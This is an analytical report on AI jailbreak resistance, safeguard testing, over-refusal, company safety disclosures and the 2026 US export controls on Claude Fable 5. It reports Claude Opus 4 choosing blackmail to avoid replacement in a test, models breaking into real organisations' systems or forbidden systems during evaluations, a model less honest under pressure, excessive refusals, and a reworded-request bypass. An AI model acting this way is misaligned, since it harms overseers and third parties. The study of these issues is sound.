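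On these figures, the times have not kept rising since 2025. But the subjects and the testers' access differ, and the testers have improved. Davies says his team develops more sophisticated attacks whenever the defenders make progress. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If the attackers are improving and still need several hours, the defences must be improving too, though this does not make the public any safer.

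### Money or intelligence?

The UK AI Security Institute compared how well models resisted attacks in a public competition with their scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. The scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R squared = 0.097). This weak relationship counts against some researchers' earlier hope that models would become harder to trick simply by becoming smarter, and so better at seeing what the user is up to.

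Money is only one possible explanation for the other 90%. AISI says effort and resources mostly determine how strong the safeguards are, but it bases this on its experience with the companies, because it has no figures for what each one spent. Its best evidence is probably the model that took five hours to break on biology and ten minutes on other subjects. The model was equally intelligent in both tests, so the difference must come from what the company had built and trained for each subject, or from the nature of the subjects.

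Tests from July 2026 support the same conclusion. FAR.AI, a research non-profit in Berkeley, tested four leading models with 1,000 random combinations of known jailbreak techniques and 500 combinations that experts put together. The requests covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, and cyberattacks. Timm and colleagues called a jailbreak universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of these subjects.

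| Model | Found at random | Found with expert guidance | Cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives the last two costs as statistical lower limits. A zero in this table means that the cheap methods failed, but the model may still be insecure. FAR.AI left out attacks that adjust to the model's replies, and AISI succeeded against GPT-5.6. All four companies make models near the frontier, and FAR.AI says that for every weakness it found, some other company already uses a publicly described defence. A gap of over a hundredfold is hard to explain except by how much the companies have chosen to do.

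Expert-guided testing found ten universal jailbreaks on biology in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5. In each of the other four subjects, it found about as many in Grok 4.5 as in Grok 4.3, or more. xAI appears to have strengthened the model's defenses in biology but not in the other subjects, though part of the change may have been an accidental effect of training.

### Who or what caused the hardening?

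Anthropic says it introduced its classifiers because of its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, which sets the protections a model needs as it becomes more dangerous. The policy required stronger safeguards once Anthropic could no longer rule out that a model would give someone with basic scientific training real help in building a weapon. In June 2025, OpenAI's models were approaching the "high" level for biology in its own risk framework, and OpenAI likewise says this led it to strengthen safeguards, expand testing and work with outside experts.

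These are the companies' own accounts of their motives, and a company would rather say that it followed its principles than that a newspaper embarrassed it. But the accounts fit what the companies did. They introduced their strongest defences when the models became capable enough to be dangerous, and in the subjects that their policies named. If mockery had been the main cause, we would expect them to have begun with the failures that people laughed at.

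News coverage may have helped shape what the policy required, two years before the classifiers appeared. Anthropic says that when it wrote the commitment, universal jailbreaks were "widely accessible and easy for almost anyone to use". People who followed the news in 2023 knew this from coverage of DAN and the Carnegie Mellon study. The influence of the press would be difficult to prove, because the same researchers who talked to reporters also talked to the companies.

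Governments gave more practical help. OpenAI let AISI switch off parts of its biology safeguards during tests so that it could look for flaws in each layer. Anthropic also had AISI attack its classifiers, and Davies says his team worked with both companies to fix the flaws it found. This improved the defences, but the companies had already decided to build them and had invited the testers. The US government did not use compulsion until June 2026, when its order over Fable 5 led Anthropic to retrain a classifier.

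Public embarrassment alone has not been enough to make companies repair the underlying weakness. Grok has had some of the worst press of any chatbot, along with a lawsuit over fake sexual images and complaints to French regulators, yet it came last in FAR.AI's tests. In the early 2000s, publicity did help push Microsoft to overhaul how it wrote software and improve security generally, so perhaps coverage of AI has been too scattered or too light-hearted to do the same.

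A ranking like FAR.AI's compares named companies on the same test. Because FAR.AI has kept some of its attacks secret, a company can't improve its position much by blocking the prompts that appear in news stories. The ranking is only a few months old, so it's too early to say whether Google or SpaceXAI will respond to it.

### Weapons and nudes

Companies defend embarrassing subjects less well partly because those subjects are harder to defend. The UK AI Security Institute points out that a subject with few harmless uses is easier to defend, because blocking it inconveniences fewer people. Hardly anyone needs to know how to spread a pathogen, but many people want help with violent fiction, medical drawings or jokes in bad taste, and a filter for those will make more mistakes.

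But this explanation is incomplete. Fake nudes of real people who haven't consented have no harmless use that would justify a weak safeguard, and the press has covered them for years. Cyberattacks overlap enormously with legitimate work, yet OpenAI and Anthropic have hardened their models against them. How dangerous the companies think a misuse is probably matters more than how hard it is to prevent. Their risk policies are about mass casualties and large-scale attacks, and a fake nude, however much it hurts the person in it, is not on that scale.

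Companies have also become more willing to say that a publicised jailbreak isn't a real one. After Fable 5 came out, a well-known jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator posted screenshots of answers about chemistry, explosives and hacking, along with what he said were the model's hidden instructions. An Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek that this was not a jailbreak of the safety systems, because a real one would have to get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help.

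The distinction is fair, and it lets a company spend its time on the worst dangers, but it also lets the company decide which of its failures count. Screenshots of the answers aren't enough to judge how much they would help an attacker, and the people best placed to judge work for the company or for a government.

### What harmless users pay

Stricter safeguards can also block harmless requests, which the news rarely covers. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it blocked almost every question about biology. Anthropic knew this would frustrate people with legitimate questions, but the alternative was to delay the model for everybody by weeks or months. In August, the retrained classifier cut the number of biology questions sent to a weaker model by about 85%, and people could ask about their symptoms or lab results. Questions about virology, toxicology and the design of molecules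 still went to the weaker model, so professional researchers could not use Fable 5 for much of their work.

Similarly, in cybersecurity, Anthropic had already given Fable 5 a larger safety margin than its earlier models before it retrained the classifier in response to the government's order. Anthropic says the next version, Fable 5.1, makes fewer false refusals than Fable 5 did at release, though more than its less capable model Opus 5. It also says it has found no evidence of a Fable 5.1 jailbreak in the most serious category.

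OpenAI's biology figures cover both sides of the trade-off between blocking dangerous requests and answering harmless ones. They measure the models' own refusals, without the separate monitors. The first two columns give the share of dangerous and borderline requests that the model handled safely, and the last gives the share of harmless requests that it did not refuse.

| Model | Severe | Dual use | Harmless |
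|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 90.0% | 92.1% | 84.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.1% | 95.5% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 95.8% | 92.6% | 91.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.3% | 91.1% | 98.9% |

Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, OpenAI made the model safer but doubled its false refusals, from about 15% to 30%. This is the crude kind of repair, in which the model just refuses more. OpenAI then reduced false refusals to about 1%, but the model gave unsafe answers to severe requests slightly more often. GPT-5.6 Sol still handles both severe and harmless requests better than GPT-5.2 did, so a company that works on the problem can improve both. OpenAI calls the latest change a slight regression in safety. It can accept one more easily because the monitors provide another layer of protection.

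OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, its next major model, refuses 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also retested Astra against jailbreaks from earlier rounds and ran new automated attacks, which is the right way to look for variants of known jailbreaks. The improvement may be smaller than it seems if Astra also refuses more requests from ordinary programmers.

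### Jokes about prudish chatbots

The press also mocks chatbots for refusing too much. GZERO Media's *The sexy side of AI* begins, "ChatGPT is a prude." In May 2024, OpenAI published draft rules in which ChatGPT declined to write a steamy story set on a train. According to Michigan Public, Joanne Jang, who worked on the rules, told reporters that ChatGPT should perhaps be able to write such a story, and that the same might apply to images as long as they were not abusive.

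OpenAI loosened its rules for images in March 2025. Jang, by then in charge of how its models behave, said the company was moving away from "blanket refusals in sensitive areas" and towards preventing real harm. Willison (2025) quoted her statement with approval in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*. Jang argued that AI company employees should not decide what other people may create. She didn't mention ridicule, and OpenAI also had an obvious commercial reason to please its users.

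Google's Gemini chatbot is a stronger case. In February 2024, people mocked it for drawing historical figures such as Nazi-era soldiers as racially diverse, and for refusing some requests for pictures of white people. Within days, Google stopped it from drawing people. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, said the model had become far more cautious than Google intended and had treated harmless requests as sensitive. Google restored the feature about six months later. Ridicule of excessive caution plainly changed the product, though the anger was as much about politics as about refusals.

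Complaints about false refusals may put steadier pressure on companies, because anyone with an ordinary question can be refused, while few users ever see a dangerous answer. A company that loosens its rules also puts pressure on its competitors. Malwarebytes cites a study by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a non-profit, which found that some companies' safety frameworks allow them to weaken their safeguards if a competitor does so first.

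## How have companies changed what they say about their safeguards?

AI companies publish far more about their safeguards than they did in 2022, and much of it is now numerical. They have admitted from the start that safeguards sometimes fail, but their newer claims are harder for a newspaper to contradict, because a screenshot of one bad answer does little to disprove a statement about hours of testing.

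### From "safer" to counted hours

When it launched ChatGPT, OpenAI (2022) mentioned "substantial reductions in harmful and untruthful outputs" but gave no figures. It warned that the model would sometimes follow harmful instructions, that rewording a question could change the answer, and that its content filter would miss some things "for now". The early jailbreak stories embarrassed OpenAI but didn't contradict these statements.

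When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it said it had spent six months making the model "safer and more aligned", and that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content. The product page didn't give the rate for either model. GPT-4 would have answered 9% of the requests if GPT-3.5 had answered half of them, and 1.8% if GPT-3.5 had answered a tenth. But the *GPT-4 System Card*, OpenAI's report on the model's abilities and risks, described the safeguards as "limited" and "brittle in some cases".

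In May 2025, Anthropic claimed that it was now "significantly more difficult" to develop or obtain universal jailbreaks for questions about weapons with Claude Opus 4. It cited 3,000 hours of red-teaming on an early version of its classifiers. It also said that protection was weaker against an attacker who needed only a little help from the model, and that it did not read its own policy as requiring safeguards that always work.

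Anthropic's June 9 announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), opens by describing Fable 5 as a model "that we've made safe for general use". Much further down, Anthropic reports that a bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, that the UK's AISI had made progress towards one in a short test, and that preventing them completely is "likely impossible". Anthropic aimed to make jailbreaks slow and costly enough to catch before anyone could use them at scale. Many readers will have seen only the first claim. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) described safeguards that "prevent everyday coders from using the model to hack infrastructure". That is defensible for everyday coders, but it conveys more certainty than Anthropic's account. The US government issued its order against the model three days later.

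In September, OpenAI published its warnings about GPT-6 Astra before releasing the model. Astra was the first model to reach the "Critical" level for hacking in OpenAI's risk framework. OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development and release to strengthen the safeguards, and it told users to expect some interruptions to legitimate work. In Astra's system card, OpenAI called the model "significantly more robust to jailbreaks" than GPT-5.6 Sol.

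In November, Anthropic wrote in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that "strong" safeguards allowed it to offer Fable 5.2 to everyone. Three weeks later, the company's chief executive said its classifiers were inadequate for more capable models. Both statements can be true, since a safeguard only has to be strong enough for the model it is used with, but readers learn very little from the word "strong" alone.

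### What an outsider can check

| Model | Claim | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 2022 | It will sometimes follow harmful instructions | Yes, with one example |
| GPT-4, 2023 | It is 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to answer disallowed requests | Only roughly, since OpenAI used its own test requests |
| Claude Opus 4, 2025 | Universal jailbreaks on weapons are much harder to find | Yes, but only with expert testers and plenty of time |
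| Claude Fable 5, 2026 | A bug bounty found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours | No, though outsiders can look for one themselves |
| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | It refuses 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak tests | Only roughly, since OpenAI used its own tests |

A count of testing hours can sound more reassuring than it is. If testers find universal jailbreaks at a steady average rate of *r* per hour, the chance that they find none in 1,000 hours is e^(−1000r), which falls to 5% when *r* is about 0.003, or one jailbreak every 333 hours. So a clean result over 1,000 hours can't rule out a jailbreak that takes about 350 hours to find, which is roughly what nine people work in a week. Testers also differ a lot in skill, so a skilled tester's hours count for more. Four people succeeded in Anthropic's public challenge after all its invited testers had failed against an earlier version.

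The result also depends on what counts as a universal jailbreak. In 2025 Anthropic used the term for a method that extracts detailed and accurate answers to most questions in a subject. In its Fable 5 announcement, Anthropic used it for a method that lets people use the model "as if its safeguards were not present", which sounds stricter. A stricter definition makes it easier for a company to report that nobody has found a universal jailbreak.

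Newer reports give outsiders more detail to dispute. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 names the firms that tested its defences against cyberattacks and describes what they did. One of them, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours and reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic read the transcripts and concluded that in every case the testers had made only requests its policy allows. In four cases the testers produced a working attack, but a weaker model had supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have produced comparable results unaided. Readers can judge whether Anthropic was too lenient on itself only because it published these details.

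Two days after releasing the original Fable 5, Anthropic added a dated list of corrections to the model's *System Card* (2026). Most are trivial, but the list also shows that Anthropic had already changed the safeguard on requests about developing AI models, so that an older model would answer them instead. Few outsiders would have noticed this change without the list.

Even a detailed report may not show how the company reached its conclusion. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides by "vibes" whether a model has crossed one of its risk thresholds. He thinks most of the decisions are good and agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of the higher threshold for biology, but he wants to know which result would have crossed it. If a company doesn't say in advance which results would cross a threshold, outsiders can check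 its figures but can't tell whether they justify its conclusion.

### The blackmail test

In May 2025 Anthropic published a 120-page system card for Claude Opus 4. In one test, the model worked as an assistant at an invented company, where emails revealed that the engineer about to replace it was having an affair. Anthropic designed the scenario so that the model could either accept its replacement or try blackmail. It chose blackmail in 84% of runs, even when the emails said that the new model shared its values. The case shows how the press treats a company that publishes something alarming about its own product, although it wasn't a jailbreak, since no user had tricked the model.

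TechCrunch's headline was "Anthropic's new AI model turns to blackmail when engineers try to take it offline". The BBC's was "AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed". Neither headline mentions that the blackmail happened in a test. Within days, Sharon Goldman warned in Fortune that coverage like this could make companies less willing to publish such findings. Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, had already deleted a post because people were taking it out of context. The post said that in tests the model might contact the press or regulators about a user's serious wrongdoing.

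Anthropic as a company continued to disclose such results. In June 2025 it published similar tests on 16 models from several companies, in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4 each resorted to blackmail 96% of the time. Publishing these results also helped Anthropic by showing that its competitors had the same problem. The disclosures don't seem to have driven customers away. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to over $5 billion by August.

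Later system cards have generally been longer, with the one for Fable 5 running to 319 pages, and they still include unflattering findings. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 reports that the model was less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, and that it accepted unverifiable claims of permission somewhat more readily than Opus 5. Cisco Talos had found criminals using the same kind of weakness a month earlier.

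The hacking incidents of 2026 suggest that one company's disclosure can lead to another's. On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face during a test. Anthropic then searched its own records, and nine days later its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had gained access to the systems of three real organisations. That September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth case, which the first search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed. Anthropic noticed the gap while collecting transcripts to share with METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. It then searched 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Anthropic probably had less reason to keep quiet once an outside group was about to look at the records.

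Any punishment for this candour has come from regulators and courts rather than customers. The FTC subpoenaed two companies that had publicly disclosed their security incidents, though its investigation began too early to be simply a penalty for honesty. A lawyer at a third company might still conclude that it is safer not to search 481 million transcripts.

### Warnings as advertising

Some critics think alarming disclosures are good for business. The historian Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that accepts and spreads a company's exaggerated claims about its technology. *The AI Con* (2025), by the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, argues that warnings of catastrophe and promises of paradise both make AI seem more powerful than it is. The suspicion goes back at least to 2019, when OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 as too dangerous and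 some researchers accused it of seeking publicity. OpenAI released the full model nine months later, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

OpenAI's announcement of Astra in September 2026 shows how a warning can also serve as a sales pitch. To explain why Astra was dangerous, OpenAI reported that the model had scored 100% on a public test of hacking ability and had discovered two previously unknown flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. A company looking for holes in its own systems could read these results as selling points, and OpenAI planned to offer security workers access to those abilities. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* called the model "so controversial" in its headline, but explained in the text that ordinary users could not simply ask it to attack well-defended systems. Anthropic did something similar in June, when its paragraph on why only a small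 group could use Mythos 5 also described the model's cybersecurity abilities as the strongest "of any model in the world".

Companies' desire to advertise how powerful their models are doesn't fully explain what they disclose, because Anthropic has also revealed its own carelessness. It disclosed that its four incidents happened because a misconfiguration connected a supposedly isolated test to the internet, and that its first search missed one of them. It also disclosed that the contractor chats had gone unfiltered for eleven months.

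Companies can more easily publish embarrassing facts about a model once a newer one has improved on it. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, had tried to break into forbidden systems in 56% of one set of tests. It reported this while announcing that Astra never tried. Most of the claims about harmful requests in OpenAI's safety summary for Astra also describe improvements on GPT-5.6 Sol. This information is useful, but OpenAI published it when it made the new product look good. Anthropic's report that Fable 5.1 was less honest than its predecessors is better evidence of candour, because it concerned the product Anthropic was launching that day.

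### Openness and silence after ridicule

In May 2025 Grok began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into answers about unrelated subjects, and people widely mocked it. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions and began publishing those instructions online. When Grok praised Hitler in July, outsiders could see from the published instructions that xAI had recently told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, and that xAI then removed the line.

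Publishing a model's instructions takes very little effort, however, and the instructions don't show how well the model resists jailbreaks. The day after the Hitler posts, xAI released Grok 4 without any report on its safety tests. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised this, and xAI published a short report in August, about six weeks after the release. It had been much quicker to share information about the specific problem that embarrassed it.

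DeepSeek said more about safety after its bad publicity, but the publicity may not have been the main reason. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, an analysis from FAR.AI in early 2025, found no reported safety evaluation of R1. That September, DeepSeek published a peer-reviewed paper on R1 in Nature that included safety tests. The paper rated the model's safety as moderate on its own, about level with GPT-4o, and considerably better with DeepSeek's filtering system. According to Nature, DeepSeek added details about safety in response to the reviewers. The headlines about Cisco's test may have made the reviewers more likely to ask, but reviewers, unlike reporters, can also hold up a paper until they get an answer.

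Other companies published safety reports late or not at all, even without a scandal. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a first safety report, with little detail, about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. Competition is a more likely cause than fear of mockery, since reports take time to write and rivals were releasing models every few weeks.

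Since January 2026, a California law has required large developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model. Anthropic lists that law and the European Union's code of practice among the rules it has to follow. A system card from 2026 is therefore weaker evidence of a company's openness than one from 2023.

### Has disclosure increased?

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities produce, scores AI companies out of 100 on what they reveal about their models. The average was 37 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and 40 in December 2025. Companies appear to have become more open and then nearly as secretive as they were in 2023.

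The 2024 and 2025 scores are only roughly comparable. In 2024 companies sent in their own reports, which probably raised the scores, and in 2025 the researchers revised the questions and the list of companies. Scores in 2025 also ranged from 95 for IBM to 14 for xAI and Midjourney, so the average doesn't describe any of the companies very well.

The index also covers much more than safeguards. In 2025 companies revealed least about their training data, the computing power they used, and what people did with the models after release. They have commercial and legal reasons to keep this information private, including competition and copyright lawsuits, and jailbreak stories rarely mention these topics. Several companies seem to have published longer safety reports every year while revealing less about how they build their models.

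The AI Safety Index, published by a campaign group called the Future of Life Institute, uses a panel of experts to grade companies on what they do as well as what they publish. Between December 2024 and December 2025, grades rose for the two companies that already disclosed the most, Anthropic (from C to C+) and OpenAI (from D+ to C+). xAI, which had some of the worst press, moved only from D- to D.

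### Tests with and without safeguards

A model can fail to help an attacker because its safeguards work or because it doesn't know enough, and a single test result doesn't show which. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* therefore recommends that companies publish two sets of test results. Tests without the safeguards show what an attacker would get by defeating them or stealing the model, while tests with the safeguards in place, including under attack, show how hard they are to defeat.

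In early 2025, few companies reported what their models could do both with and without safeguards. According to *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, OpenAI did so for o1, while Anthropic reported only what Claude 3.5 could do when it rarely refused, and Google reported only results for Gemini 1.5 with safeguards. OpenAI had begun to do this two years earlier, when it published answers from an early version of GPT-4 next to answers from the released version, though it admitted cherry-picking the examples.

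FAR.AI then tried the idea on four models. It couldn't get versions without safeguards, so it measured their knowledge with chemistry questions harmless enough for the models to answer. It then turned these into requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make. GPT-4o and o1 both answered 70-75% of the chemistry questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. Gemini 1.5 Pro also complied with fewer than 15% but got only 45% of the questions right, so its safeguards had less knowledge to protect. A successor with more knowledge and the same safeguards would be a bigger risk.

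Anthropic's results for Fable 5.1 show how much a single number can leave out. They give the share of harmful requests that each model handled safely, first with no added instructions and then with the instructions Anthropic uses in its own chatbot. Neither set of results includes the effect of the classifiers.

| Model | Without added instructions | In Anthropic's chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% |
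| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% |

Fable 5.1 looks exactly as safe as Fable 5 in the chatbot, but only because of instructions added to the model there. Without them, Fable 5.1 gave a harmful answer in about 5.3% of cases, compared with 3.1% for Fable 5. This matters to businesses that build their own products on the model, because they write their own instructions. Anthropic points out that its grading was deliberately strict and that many of the answers it marked as harmful discouraged drug use but gave too much detail.

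One argument against publishing results from tests run without safeguards is that criminals can use them to identify the model most worth attacking, and newspapers can report the most frightening number. In one test, Mythos 5.1 turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks in 245 of 250 attempts, which would make an alarming headline if the reporter left out that the public can't use the version tested. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* proposes a compromise in which companies at least say whether a model has crossed a danger threshold set in advance, and governments test the unprotected version themselves.

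Test results with safeguards in place can also mislead if nobody tried to get past them. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it published a chart showing that the model made no progress on a series of hacking tasks because the classifiers blocked it. According to the caption, the tests "did not involve attempts to evade safeguards". The chart therefore shows that the classifiers recognise undisguised attacks, but not whether they recognise attacks disguised by a jailbreak. OpenAI's test of GPT-5.6 was more informative because it included a jailbreak.

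## What happened when a simple bypass took a model off the market?

In June 2026 a simple bypass led the US government to restrict Anthropic's two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Fable 5 was offline for about two and a half weeks. Officials had learned of the bypass from Amazon, not from a news story, so the case is good evidence of how much a simple bypass can hurt a company but weak evidence about the effect of news coverage.

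### Launch week

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday, June 9. It said Fable 5's safeguards were now "robust enough for a general release", according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*. Some headlines went further, such as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which made the model sound incapable of hacking, although Anthropic had conceded that it probably couldn't prevent every jailbreak.

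Users first complained that the model refused too much. The Register collected examples in *It blocked us at 'hello'*. Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling, reported that the classifier switched him to an older model in nearly every session he ran in Anthropic's programming tool, including one where he had typed only "hello". Anthropic had warned Fortune (2026) that the safeguards might block some harmless requests at first.

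Users also objected to a safeguard that invisibly limited help with developing advanced AI models. By June 10 Anthropic had told Fortune (2026) that it would make the restriction visible, and had apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". Public criticism had changed a safeguard in about a day, without government involvement. The change was easy to make, though, since Anthropic kept the restriction itself.

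Pliny the Liberator separately posted jailbreak claims on X that week, but accounts of the government's decision trace it to Amazon's report, not to his posts. Anthropic said that some of the answers in his screenshots had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that was already public, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*.

### Amazon's report

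Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, got Fable 5 to find and repair software flaws after the model had at first refused to look for them. Herrera and Nolan (2026) reported in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the bypass to White House officials during a call scheduled about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so that day. He also told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, not just Anthropic's.

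Politico's *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) gives a slightly different account, citing a source who said Amazon was answering a government request for feedback. It's still unclear whether the researchers ran the test on their own initiative. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, but nobody has described those companies' findings in any detail.

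On Friday the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter imposing export controls. The company now needed a licence to let any foreign nationals use either model, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everybody. Quartz (2026), summarising the Wall Street Journal, reported that President Trump had personally authorised the restriction.

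The order's legal basis was new. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the Commerce Department had published opinions since 2009 that treated remote access to software as not being an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

### The 90-minute deadline

The two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. The first three times below come from people close to the company.

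| Friday, June 12 (Eastern time) | Event |
|---|---|
| About noon | The White House first asks to speak to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive |
| 1 p.m. | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take the models down |
| By about 1:15 p.m. | Amodei is on the phone with senior officials |
| 5:21 p.m. | Lutnick's letter arrives |
| About 10 p.m. | Users have lost access |

The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* instead counts the 90 minutes from the letter, which is probably a mistake. The Decoder relied partly on Axios, whose updated story puts the deadline at 1 p.m. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* also places the deadline in the first call. A deadline counted from the letter would have expired at about 6:50, roughly three hours before Anthropic finished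 switching the models off.

A senior White House official told Cai and Haslett that the controls came "after begging them for hours to work with us". A person close to Anthropic replied that there was never any begging, "just a declared 90 minute deadline". Both could be describing the same afternoon, since Amodei took part in three calls and more than four hours passed between the ultimatum and the letter. Officials might remember a long attempt at persuasion, while Anthropic might remember the threat that began it.

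The more important dispute is whether Anthropic refused to fix the bypass. David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, said that officials had asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, and that he refused. Anthropic's side said it had never refused to fix anything and had received no details of the threat. In Cai and Haslett's account, Amodei asked for more time and information, argued that the bypass was narrow, and made no commitment to withdraw the models. Officials who wanted the models down that day could easily have heard this as a refusal. Most of these details come from anonymous sources with a side to defend, and they disagree even about whether Amodei was at a wellness retreat when the White House first called.

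### Did the bypass make Fable 5 dangerous?

Anthropic's own warnings had made even a small bypass harder to dismiss. In a statement that the blogger Mowshowitz reproduced at length, Sacks argued that Fable 5 was simply Mythos with guardrails, so anyone who got past the guardrails would have Mythos's hacking abilities. He added that Anthropic itself had promoted the idea that Mythos was a cyberweapon. A White House official told Cai and Haslett that colleagues had heard Amodei compare the technology's dangers to those of a nuclear bomb and were baffled when he wouldn't take the model down over a known weakness.

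Anthropic replied on the day of the order with its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. It said the demonstration it had seen revealed a few minor flaws that were already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. When Anthropic later tested this, several weaker models found the same flaws as Fable 5. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models that Anthropic tried could do the same, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap model.

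The closest thing to an independent check came from Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, helped write the international standards on disclosing software flaws, and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. Anthropic sent her the Amazon report and asked for her opinion, but she told The Atlantic that the company wasn't paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026).

In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris concluded that the researchers had done the ordinary work of people who defend software, "not a guardrail bypass". They had given the models open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. They then needed several manual steps to turn the model's repairs into scripts for testing them. Moussouris also thought nobody could fix the model's behaviour without making it worse at defence.

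The bypass was a jailbreak in the usual sense, because Fable 5 refused a task and then did much the same thing after the researchers reworded the request. Moussouris argues more convincingly that the safeguard had no good reason to block the task. Anthropic partly agrees, calling the behaviour a borderline case that fell inside its classifiers' safety margin.

More than 100 security professionals, most of whom had not seen the report, sided with her in an open letter to the government. They wrote that Mythos-class models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. SC Media also quoted two critics of the letter. One of them, Davi Ottenheimer, opposed the export controls too, but complained that some signatories had earlier described the same abilities as a threat.

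The comparison with weaker models shows that Amazon's demonstration was unimpressive, but not how Fable 5 would have performed if someone had used the same approach on much harder code. Neither Anthropic nor Moussouris describes such a test. Kahn (2026), in *‘Fix this code’*, pointed out that an attacker could use the technique too, since the model has to find a flaw before it can repair it. If Fable 5 is better than its rivals at finding difficult flaws, the bypass might have been more useful to an attacker than the demonstration suggests.

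The government has published much less to support its view. A White House official said the National Security Agency (NSA) had looked at Amazon's findings and that officials felt they had "proof". Fox Business reported that Amazon and the five other companies had found a way to unlock the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model, which is far more than Moussouris saw in Amazon's report. Perhaps one of the other companies had found something worse. But Anthropic says researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's own testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". On the public evidence, Anthropic has the stronger technical argument.

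### Other reasons for the order

The bypass came at a bad time for Anthropic. In March the Pentagon had labelled it a supply-chain risk because the company would not let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. Sacks insisted that this dispute had nothing to do with the export controls.

Officials were also unhappy about who could use Mythos. Herrera and Nolan, drawing on the Washington Post, reported that the government had approved a list of 111 organisations and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China. Anthropic cut off one global telecoms company when the government asked. Even before Fable 5 came out, the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls.

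Albergotti (2026) reported in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* that suspected Chinese access to Mythos was part of the reason for the order. Anthropic said the White House had not raised this in their conversations about the bypass.

Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) blamed the personalities involved. One official complained that colleagues who had argued for giving Anthropic another chance now felt betrayed. Another source said Anthropic had responded to Amazon's report by saying "no, we're not going to do anything, this is not a real issue".

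A month later Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. S&P Global (2026) reported that he also confirmed there had been no review by other departments and said none was required.

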